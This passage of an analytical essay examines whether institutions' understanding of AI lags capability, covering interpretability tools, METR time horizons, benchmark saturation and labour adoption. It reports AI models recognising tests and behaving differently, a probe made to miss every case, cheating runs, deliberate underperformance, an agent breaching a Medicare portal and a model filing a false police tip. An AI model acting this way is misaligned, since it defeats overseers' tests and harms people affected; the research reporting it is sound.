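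Several leading researchers have since given up on that goal, at least for now. Google DeepMind's team described its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, a member of that team and one of the field's founders, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Anthropic's team announced on 3 December 2026 that it had made a similar change, moving its focus from fully explaining models to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

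Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into ordinary text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This work is somewhat urgent because models' written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

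Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the translation method. They start with two extra copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, on the theory that the text must then contain much of the same information. A common score for this is:

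Fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The translations have revealed things that the model did not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of the real conversations examined. In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. Even with the translations, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

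A translation can have a good reconstruction score and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two translators trained for a small model. One started with sensible guesses about what the model was thinking and the other with deliberate nonsense. After training, they scored 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first translator's statements were plausible, and 99.3% of the second's were implausible. One likely reason for the similar scores is that much of the score depends on the final word of the input, which even the second translator usually identified correctly.

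Anthropic's translator for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Of its claims about general themes, 64% were plausible, compared with only 24% of its claims about details. But its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so an institution could not use that score to choose the more truthful translator. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. It also warned in May that a translator writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating every step of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens.

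Other monitors use probes, small classifiers that check the activations for a chosen concept. Probes need much less compute, but Henry cites an experiment in which researchers made a probe miss every case it was meant to catch. The researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an ordinary user would not have.

Some researchers think full explanation is closer than this suggests. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most mixtures of concepts in a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, have a sensible explanation, though Cammarata used to believe the concepts were unrelated. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of an open model, counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated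 that about 90% of neurons have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The percentages conflict less than they appear to, because knowing what most parts of a model respond to is very different from knowing how billions of connections between them produce a decision. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though some results probably do.

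*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the more practical approach, arguing that judging interpretability by its immediate usefulness will crowd out work that improves understanding. An institution may then have a monitor that works well but be unable to explain what triggered an alarm.

### Whether an institution needs an explanation

Medicine shows that people can use something safely for a long time without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could predict its effects well enough from experience, standard doses and reports of harm. This makes medicine a fairly close precedent for our lack of understanding of AI, although Amodei has called that lack essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

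Tests can predict a medicine's effects because every pill contains the same substance and regulators approve it for stated uses. Those predictions fail when the patients who take it differ from those in the tests. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide as a sedative without properly testing its effects in pregnancy, and thousands of children were born with severe defects. An AI agent's use can change much faster than a drug's. A firm may give the agent new tools one day and a new kind of customer the next, and each change makes the earlier test results less predictive.

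Rare failures are another problem. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 10,000 test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Ten million real cases could still include almost 3,000 serious mistakes. An explanation of the agent's behavior could help if it showed that a certain kind of mistake was impossible or identified the conditions that cause it.

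Aviation relies more on explanation. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in early 1954, engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked from fatigue. The crashes alone justified grounding the fleet, but engineers had to know the cause before they could design a safer cabin and look for the same weakness in other aircraft. The investigators at OpenAI faced a similar task, but they could not reproduce the failure in a controlled test.

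The comparison with both industries fails when a model can tell that someone is testing it. Henry recounts how Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. It behaved well in all of them, which would normally suggest a true misconduct rate below about 3%. But in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. When researchers altered its activations to suppress that suspicion, misconduct rose to as much as 8% or 9%, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random alterations had no such effect.

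Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model had been scheming. Even the worst rate was below the previous model's rate of about 11%. But for someone relying on the original test, the model's motive matters less than the inaccurate prediction, and correcting that prediction required access to the model's internals.

Better checking can sometimes solve this problem without an explanation of how the system works. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected a laboratory test, and researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Companies can likewise monitor their agents in real work. That is reasonable when an agent might make unfair insurance offers, because the insurer can find them and repay the customers, but not when an agent could shut down a hospital's computers the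 first time it misbehaves.

People affected by a decision may also want reasons even when the decision is right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible justifications look arbitrary and erode belief in the authority that made them. A homeowner whose claim the insurer refused needs to know that the policy excludes slow leaks and that her photographs show old rust, so that she can dispute either point. The insurer can explain this without examining the model's neurons. It can also test whether the agent relied on her postcode by changing the postcode and running the claim again.

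For routine decisions that staff can check and reverse, it is enough to predict the system's behavior reliably, provided that the firm repeats its tests whenever the system changes. The case for requiring an explanation of that behavior is much stronger for agents with wide permissions, because their worst actions may be rare, irreversible or seen only outside tests. Interpretability methods cannot yet explain such agents dependably, so an institution that enforces this requirement has to give them fewer permissions.

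### When the measure hides what matters

Scott's example of the forests suggests how institutions could go wrong in applying any such standard. Institutions need something simple to measure, and an accurate number can still leave out the danger. For example, a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation is easy to administer, but it would miss the flaw-finding pipeline that Riegler and colleagues built around a tiny model.

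*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a "legibility trap" in public agencies that consult communities about AI. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, so it keeps the comments that fit its categories and loses those that would most limit its power. For example, a resident can easily use a form to report that a benefits system has her address wrong, but the form may have no place for her objection that the agency should not be using the system at all.

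Measuring something can also change it, as the timber tables changed the forest. If a regulator adopts one benchmark, developers have good reason to train their models until they pass it. Scores will rise, but they will gradually predict less accurately how the models behave elsewhere. Claude appeared to recognize many benchmark problems, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

Institutions need measures, and Beckmann's nails did give officials a better count of the trees. But institutions can also have someone examine a sample of the cases behind each number. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful material out of Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI grader scored 40% of them as successful. One of the researchers read the 90 supposed successes and found no harmful instructions that anyone could act on. The grader had often given credit to well-organised refusals. Two automated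 graders using a published standard, which gives credit for partial help, put the success rate at about 12% and 5%.

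## Whether understanding is falling behind capability

An institution can read its measurements correctly and still misjudge AI because the measurements are old. Suppose a health regulator writes a rule this year using tests of the models that hospitals could buy 18 months ago. The size of its mistake depends on how much the models have improved since then. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the institution's picture is *t* months old, then:

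Actual capability / capability in the institution's picture = 2^(*t*/*d*)

If capability doubles every seven months, an 18-month delay makes the regulator underestimate it by a factor of about 6, and a 36-month delay by a factor of about 35.

Premise 2 of the overhang argument holds that institutions come to understand AI systems more slowly than capability grows. A delay alone doesn't establish this. A regulator that is always 18 months behind always underestimates the length of tasks models can do by the same factor of 6. Its absolute error grows, because it will think models can do one-hour tasks when they can do six-hour ones, and later think they can do ten-hour tasks when they can do 60-hour ones. But the ratio grows only if the delay lengthens or the doubling time shortens, and halving the doubling time squares the ratio.

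A regulator that knows the trend can also correct for a steady delay by multiplying its old figure by 6. This stops working when the trend changes. If the doubling time has dropped to 3.6 months without the regulator noticing, the true factor is 32, so the corrected figure is less than a fifth of the true value.

### How fast time horizons have grown

The best-known measure with a doubling time is METR's time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

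A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chances vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start each task with little background, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

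METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 196 days across models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023, and every 89 days across those since 2024. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

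These doubling times make a large difference to an institution with a fixed delay:

| Doubling time | Six-month delay | 18-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 35 times |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 2.6 times | 18 times | 330 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in human completion times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found in March that leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged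 its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because its horizon estimates for older models went down.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years. It can't explain a doubling time of 3.6 months for models whose horizons are already far longer.

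*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computation. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

A harder objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Extrapolating METR's chart using a general capability index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing estimates for the same models gave smaller ratios of 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June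 and October than the forecasts predicted.

An 80% threshold can make a model look worse at real work than it is. If 15% of the jobs that staff give a model are impossible as described, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam responds to an objection of this kind, and to another that Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies. Even so, the comparison shows that institutions can overestimate models as well as underestimate them. An institution that plans its staffing around METR's chart could expect far more from a model than it will do in an ordinary office.

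### Whether progress has sped up

The formula's result depends heavily on whether AI is now accelerating its own development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. He warned that this acceleration could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models.

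METR had been investigating that claim from inside Anthropic, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Progress on Anthropic's internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's broader estimate as about a twofold acceleration compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence of this.

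Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

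Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and organisational investment. A month later, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

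Google's two statements are compatible if AI's help is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The reports from Google and Anthropic could also both be correct, because the companies may be at different stages. But each company uses its own index, so outsiders cannot compare the two on a common scale.

The range in METR's estimate has large consequences for anyone working from old information. If the old doubling time was seven months and the speed-up applies equally to time horizons, an institution with an 18-month delay would underestimate capability by a factor of 10 at the low end of METR's range and more than 200 at the high end. With a twofold speed-up, it would have to cut its delay to nine months to keep its error at a factor of 6, the same as before the speed-up.

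### Research about yesterday's models

Scientific papers are one of the few sources for which researchers have measured the delay directly. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched an index of scholarly work for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on practical work in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to read the papers and checked a sample by hand.

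They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. It was smallest in scientific reasoning, at about 3 points, and largest in education, at almost 13.

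Most papers do not say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume it happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scorable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers are not typical, however. Dates appeared in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, and authors who record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

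The audit's checks allow a rough conversion from points to months. The median gap was 14.84 points when Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 when they assumed that the tests took place a year earlier. The frontier therefore moved about 11 points in a year. Two Claude models released nine months apart, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, differ by 7.9 points, which is almost the same rate. At 11 points a year, the main result of 10.45 points equals a little over 11 months, and the 3.52 points in the dated papers equals just under four.

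Readers care more about how outdated a paper's results are when it comes out. The figure of 14.84 points, equivalent to about 16 months, measures this and barely depends on guesses about test dates. If time horizons double every seven months, the typical new paper would understate the best available model's time horizon by a factor of about 5. If they double every 3.6 months, the factor would be more than 20. The error is larger for people who cite the paper a year later.

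The best evidence for premise 2 is that the gap is growing, which suggests that the delay is lengthening. The gap grows by 4.07 points a year, which adds more than four months of delay each year if the frontier advances 11 points a year. The gap grew under every assumption about test dates and on all three capability scales in the audit. But if the frontier sped up during the period, part of the growth in points reflects faster progress in models rather than researchers taking longer.

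Some of the lag comes from the use of very old models. GPT-3.5 or an earlier model was still the best one tested in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, although many of these specified only "ChatGPT" and Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the version. A different rule for such papers lowered the overall median to 9.01. Cost, access and slow publication may all contribute, but the researchers did not try to separate these causes.

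The papers rarely give readers enough information to correct for the delay. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the practice is becoming more common. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. It also did not rerun any study with a newer model, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change.

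### Worn-out tests and late reports

Specialist evaluators work much faster than journals, but their tests become less informative as models improve. On the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. A saturated test still shows a model's minimum ability, but it can no longer distinguish that model from a much better one.

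A test can also lose its value before any model reaches the top score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the popular coding benchmark of that name in February. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A higher score could therefore come from better coding or from memorizing the problems.

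METR has had the same trouble with its time horizons. It released its enlarged task set at the end of January 2026 and was already calling it "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February (METR, 2026). The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper limit of what METR could measure. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The update with longer tasks came out on 20 November, a little over six months later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons could more than triple in that time.

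Faster progress shortens the life of every such test. A set of tasks that take between one and 16 hours covers four doublings, so it lasts 28 months if horizons double every seven months, but about 14 if they double every 3.6. Replacing it also gets more expensive, because experts have to be paid for days of work on each new task. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

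Companies have also been disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the *2026 AI Index*, which found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of what developers publish about their models, fell from 58 to 40. Changes in the criteria or in the companies rated could explain part of the drop. Still, buyers and regulators who depend on published information have less of it.

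Reports of what an AI system has done can take months to arrive, as two incidents in 2026 show. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

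Such delays can come from slow detection or slow disclosure, which need different remedies. Better monitoring helps a company learn what its agent did, but it doesn't make the company tell the government. Two cases are too few to show whether delays are getting longer. Public reports of incidents may increase because companies have started looking for them.

### Where the delay has shrunk

Some outsiders now learn within weeks what AI companies are doing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement it compared to examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legally requiring embedded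 evaluators, testing and auditing.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's progress during October. That delay is very short compared with the 16 months typical of academic papers, and outsiders had previously known almost nothing about the process METR was studying.

Readers of the assessment learned much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since a good explanation of how AI speeds up research would also show other developers how to do it. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that says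 it is close to doubling its pace of progress.

The arrangement therefore narrows METR's legibility gap much more than the public's. A legislator who wants to know why METR believes AI caused the acceleration has to trust METR. That may be reasonable, as depositors trust bank examiners without seeing the bank's loan files. But examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's consent.

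Testing before release can remove the delay for some purposes. In 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Agencies may get such access only a few weeks before the public does, and only with the developer's permission. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, on elicitation, and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Outside testing now covers some of the problems that make a simple benchmark score misleading.

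Automated monitoring could cut the delay to hours, but only if it is switched on, and OpenAI's was off before the Hugging Face break-in. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag test runs in which a model may have cheated, and people then review those runs. Without the filter, reviewers would have to read more than a thousand transcripts for each model. The filter can still miss a kind of cheating that nobody set it up to detect.

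### A proof that nobody could read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people can come to trust AI work that is far too long to read. An Anthropic mathematician and Claude completed the proof, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person reading full time would need more than 20 years to read it.

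Lean breaks a proof into steps and passes them to its kernel, a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof's length and how it was found don't matter. People have to trust the kernel and the computer running it. They also have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians think they mean, but these are short enough to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the mathematician released the proof on 20 November and that Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

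By the standards of premise 2, this is a striking success. AI produced far more than people could review by hand, and the responsible institution had a reliable verdict within a day. The verdict covers only whether the theorem is true, not why, so mathematicians may spend years extracting the ideas. They have already started, and a version with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. A person reading at the same speed could finish it in about five weeks.

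The method depends on having an exact statement to check. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a claims agent to treat customers fairly. Programmers can prove narrower things, such as that an agent's payment software never sends more than $500 without a person's approval. That proof would hold however clever the agent's model became, as long as the agent could not bypass the software. It would not show that any of the smaller payments were right.

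### Whether AI can do the understanding

If AI speeds up research on capabilities, it may also speed up research on understanding and correcting models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do alignment research, the work of making models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

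People had already defined all ten failures and could score them. An agent can try a change, measure whether the model flatters users less, and keep trying overnight. Reinforcement learning has made models good at coding and mathematics for much the same reason. It is less clear whether the methods would work on the largest models, or on a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

AI has been much less useful for deciding what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so even its result is only weak evidence of judgement. In November, Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported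 a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so better performance elsewhere had evidently not carried over to this task.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters because new tests to replace worn-out benchmarks are what evaluators now need most. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

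A partial speed-up could keep the ratio from growing much. Suppose an evaluation takes ten weeks and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, so the total falls to 5.5 weeks. If capability is now growing twice as fast as before, the evaluators need to finish in five weeks, so they almost keep up. But if AI can speed up only three of the ten weeks of work, the total is still 7.3 weeks. METR's experience suggests that the human part is large. The runs for one time-horizon estimate should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because people have to fix broken tasks and review suspicious results.

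Outside evaluators may also have weaker tools than the companies they examine. The 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff comes from internal models. A regulator or university that can use only public models will probably gain less from AI, and its disadvantage will grow whenever the release gap widens.

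## Whether unused capability makes labour shocks faster

A labour ministry whose understanding of AI is two years out of date can still prepare workers in time if their jobs take 20 years to change, but not if the change takes two. The overhang argument depends on fast change, because its third premise is that people and organisations can quickly take up unused ability. Writers who agree that much ability is unused disagree about how fast it will have effects.

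### A buffer or a backlog

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest economic effects will take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a large improvement in what models can do doesn't produce an equally large change in how people work.

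Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that lets a model check commercial leases. A software company needs nine months to build a product around it, a property firm waits for its next annual budget to buy the product, and most other property firms follow over the next three years. On this reading, the adoption gap is a buffer that gives a clerk who checks leases more than four years to learn other work.

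Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They wrote before the agents of 2026, but their argument is based on how people and firms adopt technology, so refuting it would take evidence of much faster adoption, not just a stronger model.

The other reading is that the gap is a backlog of change that could arrive quickly. Its supporters can cite Clark's line from January 2025, "stop all progress today and the world still changes", although he was writing about scientific uses. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch made a similar claim about mathematics in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), arguing that people could no longer practise it in the old way even if AI progress stopped at once. Both remarks concern how much change existing models will bring, and neither rules out that the change takes decades.

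In *The Overhang* (September 2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick wrote that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". When he asked Astra for a film trailer for his new book, in 45 minutes it built an animated scene in Blender, a professional 3D program that he had not known it could operate, and added a script, voices and music. In another project, Fable 5.1 reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and two catalogues, work that Mollick thinks would have taken a human team weeks.

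But Mollick chose these projects himself and knew enough about each subject to send back a bad version. A flawed trailer also does no harm, whereas no model met the standard for paid staff on any task in Epoch AI's tests. Mollick writes that the models do weeks of work reliably only when someone guides them well, and that experts get more out of them. If so, take-up depends partly on how many experts are willing to spend their time guiding the models.

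### A simple model of take-up

The difference between the two readings is easier to see with numbers. Suppose AI could do 40% of an economy's tasks at a price worth paying and has so far automated 5%. If firms automate a fraction *k* of the unused tasks each year, then:

Change in one year = *k* × (feasible share − automated share)

The unused share is 35 percentage points, and the pace of change depends on *k*:

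| Take-up rate *k* | Automated in the first year (points) | Total automated after three years | Time until half the unused share is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 14.5% | 6.6 years |
| 0.2 | 7 | 22% | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 36% | 1 year |

The same unused share can therefore produce a slow change or a very fast one. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

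Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that this loss could happen within four years. If one in five jobs meant 20 points of tasks in the model, *k* would have to be about 0.19, well below the fastest rate in the table.

Both readings can also be right at different times, because slow adoption gives workers time to adjust but makes the shock larger if adoption later speeds up. Suppose the feasible share grows by 10 percentage points a year while *k* stays at 0.1. After three years, firms have automated 17% of tasks, but the unused share has grown from 35 points to 53 because models improved faster than firms put them to use. If *k* then jumped to 0.5, firms would automate 26 points in a single year, compared with 17.5 if the jump had come at the start.

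The model counts tasks, and employment does not necessarily fall in proportion to them. If AI cuts the labour needed to prepare a set of accounts by 20%, accountants' total hours fall when clients order the same number of accounts as before, but stay the same when clients order 25% more.

### What could raise the rate

Agents might do much of their own installation. Engineers have to connect a conventional business system to the firm's other software, which can take longer than building the system. An agent that can operate a screen and keyboard uses the programs employees already have, as Astra did when it ran Blender and then operated a video generator through Mollick's browser. This could save months of engineering. Someone would still have to decide which accounts the agent may open and who is responsible for its mistakes.

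Fitting an agent into a group of people also takes time. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate with more than 20 real teams for five months. It had the same access as a colleague and could act without being asked. It got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner did not want anyone to see, and bothered senior people with minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback to be given elsewhere.

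*k* might rise in many workplaces at once when a model crosses a reliability threshold. A tool starts to save time when its share of good drafts exceeds the time it takes to check a draft divided by the time it takes to do the task without the tool. Suppose 1,000 kinds of task have thresholds spread evenly between 20% and 90%. A model that improves from 70% to 75% becomes worth using for about 71 more of them. If half the thresholds lie between 70% and 75%, the same improvement makes it worth using for 500 more. Many firms also rent the same few models, so an upgrade can reach them in the same week, whereas each factory had to install its own electric motors.

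Nobody has mapped these thresholds across occupations, so it is unclear how closely they cluster. Mathematicians seem to have met such a cluster in 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch write that models became able to do mathematical research that year and can now produce a decent result within an hour. Programming is a counterexample, since the AI users at the company He and colleagues studied did not pull further ahead of their coworkers after any of three new models came out.

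Competitors can also push each other into using AI. If firms learn from what others have done, *k* rises as automation spreads. Suppose *k* is 0.02 times the percentage of tasks already automated, starting at 0.1. In the 40% example, firms then automate 3.5, 5.4, 7.2 and 8.0 percentage points of tasks in the first four years, before the shrinking supply of unused tasks slows them down. The yearly change more than doubles without a better model or any outside event.

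Young mathematicians already feel this pressure. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those who used AI for research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the top ChatGPT plan. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Firms can buy the same subscriptions as their rivals just as easily, but would find it harder to match three years of reorganising.

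A recession could make the change more abrupt. If 12% of a firm's staff leave each year and it adjusts only by not replacing them, it can't shrink by more than 12% a year. Layoffs have no such limit, and a manager who has to cut a department by a quarter has a strong reason to find out which of its work AI can do. When sales recover, the firm may not refill the posts. But a recession also cuts the budget for new systems and makes workers less willing to leave, so overall it could speed up or slow down the change. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The Global Governance Institute's commentary calls this "AI washing" and argues that it accounts for many of the recent high-profile layoffs.

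### What holds it back

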